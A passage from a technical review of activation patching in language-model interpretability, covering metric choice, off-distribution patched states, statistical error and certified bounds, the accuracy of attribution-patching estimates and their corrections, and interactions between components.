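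The metric also changed the relative effects of different tokens. In the factual prompts with swapped subjects, the effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise instead of swapped subjects, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so by logit difference the middle tokens had a larger effect than the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues located the recall of facts.

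Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. This metric requires the experimenter to name a wrong answer in advance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence doesn't, because it measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. Zhang and Nanda consider KL divergence a reasonable choice for finding circuits, though it also registers changes unrelated to the two names.

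Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show how far a small total effect can distort a normalised score. They scored each circuit on individual prompts by the share of the total effect it reproduced, where 1 is perfect. On one subject–verb prompt the score was off by as much as 20, although scores were good on most prompts from the same template. The extreme scores came mainly from prompts with a total effect near zero. Before normalising, the circuits' errors on these prompts tended to be smaller than on other prompts. A few such prompts can dominate an average of normalised scores. Dividing the circuit's average effect by the average total effect avoids this.

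### How much to patch at once

The peak that Zhang and Nanda reproduced came from restoring a window of several MLP layers together. When they patched GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, under the same noise, the peak was fairly weak. They also compared patching each window jointly with summing the single-layer effects within it. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

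The excess is an interaction between layers. Neighbouring layers may complete a step together that none can complete alone, or the joint patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, a bright cell in such a map shows the effect of the whole window, not of the middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

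Within a layer, the experimenter can patch the whole residual stream, one head's output or one neuron. Patching the residual stream shows large effects wherever the information passes, while patching head outputs shows them only where a head contributes something, so the two maps can look quite different without contradicting each other.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers patch learned features instead. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and treat each direction as a site. The map then depends on how they trained the autoencoder. The autoencoder may also be less necessary than people assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these features, so a description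 in neurons need not involve more parts.

### States the network never produces by itself

Unless a patch covers every route to the output, the network continues from a mixture of activations from two runs, and that mixture might not arise on any real input. The effects of such off-distribution states may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily patching can produce a state outside the range the network normally occupies. If the values of two neurons, over all inputs of one class, fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching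 single coordinates will eventually produce such a state for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

To measure the divergence in real networks, they collected natural and patched states at the same site and computed the earth mover's distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Their baseline was the distance between natural states and other natural states. The distance exceeded this baseline for all three techniques they tested: shifting a state by the average difference between two classes, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a trained subspace of it.

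A large distance can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. A divergence is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output of the patched run.

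A small network built to show the difference assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is above zero, and otherwise to class B. The patch adds the average difference between A states and B states to a B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
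| B after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patch changes the output from B to A, as the experimenter hoped, but it does so by activating unit 3, which no natural state does. You can't tell this from the output alone. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state produces A in some contexts and, in others, a third class that no natural state would produce there.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and the effect disappears when they do this. But here the nearest mixture is the plain average of the two A states, and the network also gives that average a sum of 0. So an average of natural states can be off-distribution, which is a concern for every experiment that patches in averages.

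Their main remedy is for methods that train the subspace to be patched, such as distributed alignment search (DAS). During training, they penalize the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that should carry the same information. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the share of patches that produced the predicted output. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the trained subspaces worked better on classes outside their training set.

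The penalty has no direct use in an ordinary map, where the site is fixed and nothing is trained. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it also shrinks both harmless and harmful divergence. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) repeats this criticism and provides test cases in which the harmful patches are known, so researchers can score methods for detecting them.

For ordinary patching, a control site is more practical. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports how far each patch moved the states of Google's Gemma 3, compared with the natural variation between 3,000 trials. Patches at one token position strongly affected the confidence the model expressed, while patches at the next position moved the state about as far but had a markedly different effect. General disruption would have affected both positions, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

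### Too few prompts, too many cells

Each cell is normally an average over a set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran exact patches on the connections between components of GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. An estimate from a single prompt is therefore noisy, but averaging over eight prompts would reduce the standard error to about 18% of the mean, and averaging over 500 would reduce it to about 2%.

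The error matters more once researchers turn the map into a list of important components, because a small change can push many borderline cells across the threshold. Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from repeated random resamples of the same prompts, using gradient estimates, which add their own error. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 for the resamples and about 0.8 for datasets of fresh or paraphrased prompts.

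Wording can matter much more than that. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping heavily within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase their subject–verb prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, so the two findings may be compatible. If a network handles two phrasings differently, an average over both can be stable without describing either. Mapping each template separately would reveal the difference.

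Choosing the brightest cell also biases the estimate of its effect upward, because a cell is more likely to be the brightest if sampling error raised its score. Suppose no site has any effect, and sampling error gives each cell an independent, normally distributed score with a standard error of 0.02. The highest score will average about 0.05 among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and about 0.08 among its 36,864 MLP neurons. Measuring the chosen cell again on new prompts removes this bias.

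Zhang and Nanda's rule of counting heads whose scores are more than two standard deviations from the mean doesn't solve this, because it compares a head's score with other heads' scores rather than with its own sampling error. If the scores of all 144 heads followed a normal distribution, the rule would select six or seven heads regardless of their function. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for studies that screen thousands of neurons.

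### Error bounds that survive peeking and searching

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts existing statistical tools to the problem. The experimenter first states which population of prompts and patches the claim covers, and uses a score between 0 and 1. For n independent prompts, a bound known as Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees that the measured average is within

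√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one, except with probability δ. With 500 prompts and δ = 0.05, this is 0.061. For K cells, the experimenter can divide δ by K (the Bonferroni correction), which makes all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence. Because K enters through a logarithm, even a huge search costs surprisingly little:

| Cells searched | Margin with 500 prompts | Prompts needed for a margin of 0.05 |
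|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.061 | 738 |
| 144 heads | ±0.093 | 1,732 |
| 36,864 neurons | ±0.119 | 2,841 |

These margins assume that the experimenter fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they arrive and stop when they seem convincing, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Asiaee's basic solution divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, allotting 6δ/(π²n²) to the nth prompt. These shares add up to δ, so the experimenter can check the results after every prompt and stop at any time. For a single cell at 500 prompts, this roughly doubles the margin, to 0.129.

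A betting method gives much tighter bounds when the scores vary little. It tests each possible value of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one coin and bets that the scores will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore reject any value for which the gambler reaches 20 coins.

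Asiaee tested both methods on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, patching all the heads of a circuit together. On average, the circuits recovered between 0.959 and 0.972 of the total effect. After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 with the basic method and 0.005 with betting. The basic method needed 1,875 prompts to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 0.90 of the total effect, while betting needed 102.

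The bounds require scores in a fixed range, so Asiaee clips the normalised score to lie between 0 and 1. A head that works against the right answer then scores 0 and disappears from the map, as can also happen when the metric is probability. Allowing scores from −1 to 1 would keep such heads but double the Hoeffding margin. The bounds also cover only the stated population. If all the prompts come from 15 templates, the bounds apply to new sentences from those templates but not to sentences from other templates. Asiaee also points out that the bounds do not show that the experimenter chose a sensible metric or corruption.

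### What a published map should report

Another group can redo a map only if it knows the settings behind each cell. A published map should therefore come with:

- **The prompts.** The report should give the templates, the number of pairs, any filtering and the random seed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, does most of this by stating that it patched 250 prompts, how it sampled them and with which seed.
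- **The intervention.** This includes which tokens the experimenter changed and to what, the strength of any noise, the direction of patching, and the exact site. "Layer 8" could mean a residual state, an MLP output or the middle of a window.
- **The score.** Readers need the formula, the wrong answer used in a logit difference, any clipping, and the total effect in raw units. They also need to know whether the normalising came before or after the averaging.
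- **The uncertainty.** Asiaee asks for an interval around each estimate, corrected for the number of cells searched or clearly labelled as uncorrected. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resamples and suggest, tentatively, an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
- **Checks on the code and the states.** These include replacing a state with itself. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), two of the five models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, failed this check, and their patching results were weak or unstable. The report should also say how far the real patches moved the states from their natural range, and what an equally large change did at a control site.

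## Do fast estimates match the exact effects?

Exact patching requires one run of the network per site for each pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron sites for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. For maps this detailed, researchers use attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the sites from two forward passes and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching* estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for the attention heads of GPT-2 XL, patched separately at each of 100 positions. The estimates are usually good for single attention heads and poor for large sites such as the whole residual stream. The most troublesome errors are near-zero estimates for sites that matter.

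### The estimate and its error

Backpropagation, the procedure that makes it practical to train neural networks, computes how much a small change in each internal number would change one chosen output number. It does this in one sweep from the output back to the input. Attribution patching applies backpropagation to the metric, rather than to the prediction error used in training, and keeps the result for every activation.

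Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one site's activation a, with the rest of the run as it was and the later layers free to respond. If a patch changes the activation from a to a + δ, then

exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient. When the site is a vector, this means multiplying each number's gradient by that number's change and adding up the results. The two forward passes supply δ and the backward pass supplies ∇M. The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, which is the corrupted run for denoising and the clean run for noising.

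Taylor's theorem gives the error:

exact effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δ · H · δ + remainder

H is again a matrix of second derivatives, but here it is multiplied on both sides by the change at the site, because the second-order term measures how the metric curves as this one site changes. Halving the change halves the estimate, but it reduces the second-order term to a quarter and the remainder to roughly an eighth, so small patches are much easier to estimate than large ones.

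Suppose the metric is a², where a is an activation, and the patch moves a from 1 to 3. The exact effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2 and a changes by 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. Adding it to the gradient estimate gives the exact effect, 8.

The correction doesn't always work. The function max(0, a) has gradient 0 below zero and 1 above it. Moving a from −1 to 2 changes the function by 2, but the gradient and curvature at −1 are both zero, so the estimate is 0 with or without the correction. One remedy is to split the move into two steps of 1.5 and recompute the gradient and curvature before each. The first step still gives 0, but the second starts at 0.5, where the gradient is 1, and gives 1.5. Another remedy is to average the gradient along the whole path. The gradient is 0 for the first third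 and 1 for the rest, so the average is ⅔, and multiplying it by the distance moved, 3, gives the exact change of 2.

| Metric and patch | Exact effect | Gradient | Gradient plus second-order term | Two corrected steps | Average gradient along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a², from 1 to 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| max(0, a), from −1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The gradient estimate for a whole attention layer always equals the sum of the estimates for its heads, even when the exact effects don't add up this way. An estimated map will therefore look additive within a layer because of the method, which is not evidence that the network itself is additive.

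The difference between the estimated denoising and noising maps also doesn't give the interaction. In the earlier example, where later layers turned z into z + z², the exact denoising and noising effects of M were 2 and 6, so the interaction is 4. The gradient estimates are 1 and 7, which differ by 6. The extra 2 comes from the curvature over M's own change. This error matters less for a site whose own change is a small part of the total difference between the two runs.

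### Which sites the gradient gets right

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. He reports good agreement for the outputs of heads and of nearly all layers, but poor agreement for the residual stream and the first MLP layer.

Fast estimates are less accurate for the residual stream partly because of normalisation. The network rescales the stream's vector to a standard length before each layer uses it. If a patch changes a state from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the rescaled state changes by (−1, 1), but the gradient predicts a change of (0, 1), which omits the loss of the old direction. This error hardly affects estimates for a single head, because its output is usually small and nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream.

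Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors by type of site. These are median relative errors in Pythia-410M:

| Site | Gradient estimate | Gradient plus second-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| MLP neuron, after its nonlinear function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| MLP neuron, before its nonlinear function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

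Kramár and colleagues point out that an exact patch has the same effect whether the experimenter replaces a neuron's value before or after its nonlinear function, but the estimate has less curvature to approximate after the function. In the two rows for neurons, taking the gradient after the function cuts the error to about an eighth and requires no extra computation.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the estimates' error arises in the network downstream of the site, and that the site's own nonlinearity contributes little. They found that the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own function f, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they corrected the estimates using ½f″δ², the error exceeded 750%.

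This test is weaker than it looks. If z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) its output, the chain rule gives

curvature of the metric in z = M′(a) · f″(z) + M″(a) · f′(z)²

The neuron's own curvature, f″, is multiplied by M′(a), the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The correction they tested omits this slope, which varies from neuron to neuron, so the correction could fail badly even if the neuron's own function caused all the error. The drop from 35.2% to 4.3% suggests that this function does cause most of the error for neurons, and Pythia-2.8B shows a similar drop, from 35.4% to 6.2%. For the output of an attention head, Zhang and Wang's account must be right, since there is no nonlinear function at the site itself.

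### Important sites with estimates near zero

Researchers most often use attribution patching as a first pass, then run exact patching on the sites with the largest estimates. This second step, which Kramár and colleagues call verification, removes false positives with little compute, but it misses important sites whose estimates rank too low to be checked. The team looked for these false negatives with noising experiments in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

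One source of error in the gradient estimate is saturated attention. A head turns scores into attention weights with a softmax. When only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. Suppose a patch raises a score from −8 to 2 while the other scores together act like a score of 0. The weight rises from 0.0003 to 0.88, but the slope at −8 is only about 0.0003, so the gradient estimate is a rise of 0.003. Recomputing the attention weights exactly from the patched query or key (the vectors a head compares to produce its scores), and using the gradient only from the weights onward, fixes this. Doing so for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

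The other source of error is cancellation. Suppose a site adds 1 to the metric directly through the residual stream and subtracts 0.9 through later layers, so its exact effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second part by a tenth, as 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In their example, GradDrop greatly improved the rank of three neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the size of the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so the explanation there must be somewhat different.

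AtP\* is attribution patching with both fixes. The attention fix accounted for most of the improvement on attention sites. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to differ from prompt to prompt. Plain attribution patching beat every other fast method they tried, including patching sites in groups. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts.

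### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term both to detect errors and to correct them. Computing the whole matrix H would be impractical for a large site, but the term requires only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. To get it, they compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and run a second backward pass on the result.

Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the gradient estimate:

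score = |δ · H · δ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A score near 0 means curvature hardly changes the estimate, and a score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. The a² example scores 1. For max(0, a) the score is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, but Zhang and Wang treat every estimate of exactly zero as unreliable.

An error can be easier to detect than to correct. In the saturated attention example, the slope and the curvature are both tiny but about equal, so the score is roughly 5, which clearly indicates an error. The corrected estimate is still only 0.02, far below the true rise of 0.88.

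On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all the components, but only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off. In a separate experiment on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so it is hard to predict how many components will need checking.

### How much the second-order correction helps

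For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into K steps and apply the correction at each step. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K², so using five steps should make the bound 25 times smaller.

They tested this on attention heads in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the IOI prompts, they swapped the names. For Greater-Than and factual completion, they replaced the token at one position with a random one. The metric was the log-probability of the right answer. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The last column uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at ten points along the path.

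| Task | Model | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
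| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | not run |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

Zhang and Wang also report that one correction cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% on the Greater-Than task in Gemma-2-2B. That result is hard to interpret because they also say Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers the task depends on.

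The correction works well on IOI, except in Pythia-410M, where a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual completion, it removes only 4% to 17% of the error, far less than the paper's headline figure of 72% to 90% for attention heads. That figure comes from the median over all heads, most of which have small effects.

Something other than curvature probably causes much of the remaining error. Integrated gradients should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows, but in Pythia-410M on IOI, its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On the factual prompts, five corrected steps and integrated gradients agree to within a percentage point, yet both miss the exact effects by 32% or more. These methods may be approximating something slightly different from the patch used as the reference. Until someone explains the gap, the results on the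 factual prompts are poor evidence of how wrong the gradient itself is.

The correction also improves the choice of important heads. Zhang and Wang measured what share of the top five heads by exact effect were also in the top five by estimate. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, this share rose from 70% with the gradient to 83% with five corrected steps. On IOI, the gradient identified 19 of the top 20 heads, and a single correction identified all 20. Head 11 of layer 4 moved most. It ranks 7th by exact effect, at 0.77, but the gradient estimate was only 0.17, which placed it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and moved the head to 12th place. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it in advance. The overall order of the 144 heads barely changed.

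They also built whole circuits and scored them on MIB, a public benchmark. In five of six settings, circuits built with five corrected steps scored better on both of the benchmark's measures than circuits built with either the plain gradient or a less compute-intensive form of integrated gradients.

### When a correction costs more than the exact patch

One backward pass gives the gradient at every site, but second-order corrections can't be computed as efficiently. The correction for site i should include only δᵢ · Hᵢᵢ · δᵢ, the curvature along that site's own change. Computing one Hessian-vector product for all sites together also adds δᵢ · Hᵢⱼ · δⱼ for every other site j. These interaction terms aren't part of the effect of patching site i alone. Zhang and Wang describe this batched version, which takes about three times as long as plain attribution patching. Computing the correction separately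 for each site avoids the interaction terms, but it requires separate backward passes for each site, while an exact patch for that site needs only one forward pass.

Integrated gradients can also take more compute than exact patching. Using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, while patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of GPU time per task, which they call infeasible.

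Running times confirm this. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) timed the methods on the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The methods in all but the first and last rows measured or corrected a limited number of neurons exactly and used gradient estimates for the rest. Each error is the total over all neurons on IOI prompts, as a share of the total exact effect.

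| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches on the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\* ranking, then exact patches | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Four corrected steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| Exact patches on all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.2 |

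Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The timings depend on the hardware and on how well each method runs in batches, but simple exact checks reached a lower error in a seventh of the time that even the single correction took. The more elaborate corrections seem most useful for studying why the gradient fails.

Cheaper repairs alter the backward pass itself. The methods differ in which part of the problem they address:

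| Method | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | saturated attention, cancellation between paths | curvature elsewhere, such as in MLP layers |
| Second-order correction | curvature at the starting point | bends further along the path |
| Integrated gradients, one site at a time | curvature along the whole path | nothing in principle, but it costs more than exact patching |
| Integrated gradients, all sites together | curvature, with one forward and backward pass per point | a mixture of single-site effects and interactions |
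| Relevance patching | the backward signal, by using propagation coefficients in place of gradients | an error that the Taylor formula no longer describes |
| GIM | gradient flow through softmax and normalisation | curvature elsewhere |

The ranking of these methods depends on the measure. In one comparison, Zhang and Wang found that GIM cut the error on heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, but on the five largest heads it was significantly worse than the plain gradient in 12 of 13 settings. Their comparison with AtP\* is hard to rely on for two reasons. They wrote their own version of AtP\*, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components that change activation region, which isn't the procedure Kramár and colleagues define.

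### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Patching a site exactly also shows how far off its estimate was. Zhang and colleagues found that these errors tend to have the same sign within a single prompt, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Their method, Guided-AP, therefore uses a few exact measurements to improve the estimates for unpatched sites.

It makes 256 exact measurements per layer on a single prompt. It uses 64 of them on a sample of neurons spread evenly from small estimates to large ones, then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates. The median works better than the mean here because a few errors are huge. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03, but the mean is 0.124, and adding the mean would make most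 estimates worse.

The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the total error rose in eight of nine settings, nearly doubling on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

In that model, Guided-AP reduced the error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. This is a demanding comparison, because the baseline spent the same running time on more exact patches. In Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14% to 18%. But the errors were small to begin with. On IOI in Gemma, Guided-AP's final error was about 0.9% of the total effect, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Numerical precision also affects the measurement of errors this small. When the same Gemma estimates were scored against a more precise calculation of the output, the reductions were 10% to 23%.

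Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to get the IOI error below 1%, while exact patches alone took 16.4. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact patches met the same target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.3. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, ending with an error of 1.2%.

To correct a map averaged over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured 1,600 effects on 50 calibration prompts. They then added each head's average error on those prompts to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error in the estimated average effects by 75% in one Qwen model and 79% in another. These reductions are relative to the uncorrected gradient, so they aren't comparable with the earlier figures of 17% to 26%.

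The correction can also make estimates worse. It reduces a head's average error only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the calibration measured each head only on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts weren't typical. On subject–verb agreement, the researchers couldn't establish that the correction helped.

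Calibration also takes time that could go to exact patches. Where the correction helped, it did better than extra exact patches only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. The researchers also tried using past errors to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. At the smallest budget, this took between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to become worthwhile, and in some cases it never did. Many published maps average over a few hundred prompts, and for those it is better to use the time for exact patches.

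### Language models that predict the outcome of a patch

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about patching experiments. They gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", with a short list of possible answers, and patched in states from a matching prompt about another city. Each patch covered one token position and a block of nine layers. A second copy of the model, the explainer, received the prompt, the location of the patch and the patched-in vector, which the researchers inserted as if it were a word. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and what the answer would be.

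| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without the patched-in vector | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% |

The pattern was the same when Llama-3.1-8B was the network under study. A trained copy of Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen scored 41.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But the explainer in the second row, which never saw the patched-in vector, was only four percentage points worse than the one that did, so most of the success came from learning which prompts, positions and layers tend to change the answer.

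These predictions can't replace attribution patching because they give the new answer but not the size of the effect, which is needed to fill the cells of a map. The study also includes no comparison with gradient estimates. The predictions may not save computation either, since each one requires running an explainer as large as the network it describes. Li and colleagues advise checking them against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

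### Which uses tolerate the remaining error

Fast estimates are safest for screening. *Attribution Patching* presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and patching the top candidates exactly then rules out false positives. It helps to check many more sites than are expected to matter. A check of the top 20 heads would have missed head 11 of layer 4, but a check of the top 30 would have included it. Estimates may be unnecessary for a small model, because an exact map of the heads of GPT-2 small takes only 144 patched runs per prompt.

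Rankings are less dependable, and their quality varies by task. Zhang and Wang found that the gradient's top five heads matched the exact top five 78% to 88% of the time on IOI in four models, but only 31% to 47% of the time on factual completion in three models. The order near the bottom of a ranking means little because the effects there are close together.

An estimate can have the wrong sign even when the effect is large. If the metric is a² and the patch moves a from −1 to 3, the exact effect is +8. The slope at −1 is −2, so the gradient estimate is −2 × 4 = −8. An AtP\* map made with GradDrop has no signs because it averages absolute values, so it can't distinguish a head that makes the right answer more likely from one that makes it less likely. Showing that a component makes the right answer less likely requires an exact patch.

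Estimates of small effects are unreliable for a different reason. When Zhang and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts, nearly all the errors across heads were in the same direction. This shared error can make many inactive heads look slightly active, and averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it as it would sampling error. A confidence interval computed from gradient estimates can therefore be narrow and still exclude the exact effect.

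An estimate near zero is the weakest evidence, because saturation and cancellation can both produce one at sites that matter. Kramár and colleagues partly address this problem for large maps. After verifying the top sites, they patch random subsets of the rest and compare the subsets that contain a given site with those that don't. They use the differences to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any site they missed. The calculation assumes that the effects of sites patched together roughly add up, which isn't always true. A researcher who wants to claim that a particular head has no effect can test it directly, with one patched run per prompt in each direction.

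## What does a site-by-site map miss when components work together?

Suppose two networks each have four components that output 1 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. The first network gives the right answer when at least two of its components output 1, and the second needs at least three.

| Components in their clean state | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the network that needs two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
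| Output of the network that needs three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising one component leaves three of the four components clean in either network, and denoising one leaves only that one clean. Neither patch changes the output, so the noising and denoising maps are blank for both networks, even though the total effect is 1. But if the experimenter corrupts two components at once, the first network still gives the right answer and the second doesn't. More precise single-site measurements wouldn't distinguish the networks, because the measurements are already exact.

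### Splitting a joint effect into parts

Joint patching replaces several sites in the same run. For two sites A and B that the experimenter corrupts in a clean run, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the result as

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction of A and B

The cross-interaction is how much A's effect changes when B is corrupted, which equals how much B's effect changes when A is corrupted. It is +1 in the earlier "or" network, where only corrupting both sites does any damage, and −1 in the "and" network, where corrupting the second site does no further damage. The single-component interaction has the opposite sign in each network.

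In GPT-2 small, two early MLP layers each matter more on the Greater-Than task when the other is missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated these layers (removed their contributions) by replacing each layer's output with an average over corrupted prompts. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops.

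The same bookkeeping works for larger groups:

joint effect = single effects + pair interactions + triple interactions + …

A group's interaction is its joint effect minus the single effects of its components and the interactions of all smaller groups inside it. In the network that needs three clean components, each of the six pairs has an interaction of 1, each of the four triples has −2, and the full group has 3. These add up to 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, the joint effect of all four components. Adding up only the single effects and pair interactions would predict a joint effect of 6.

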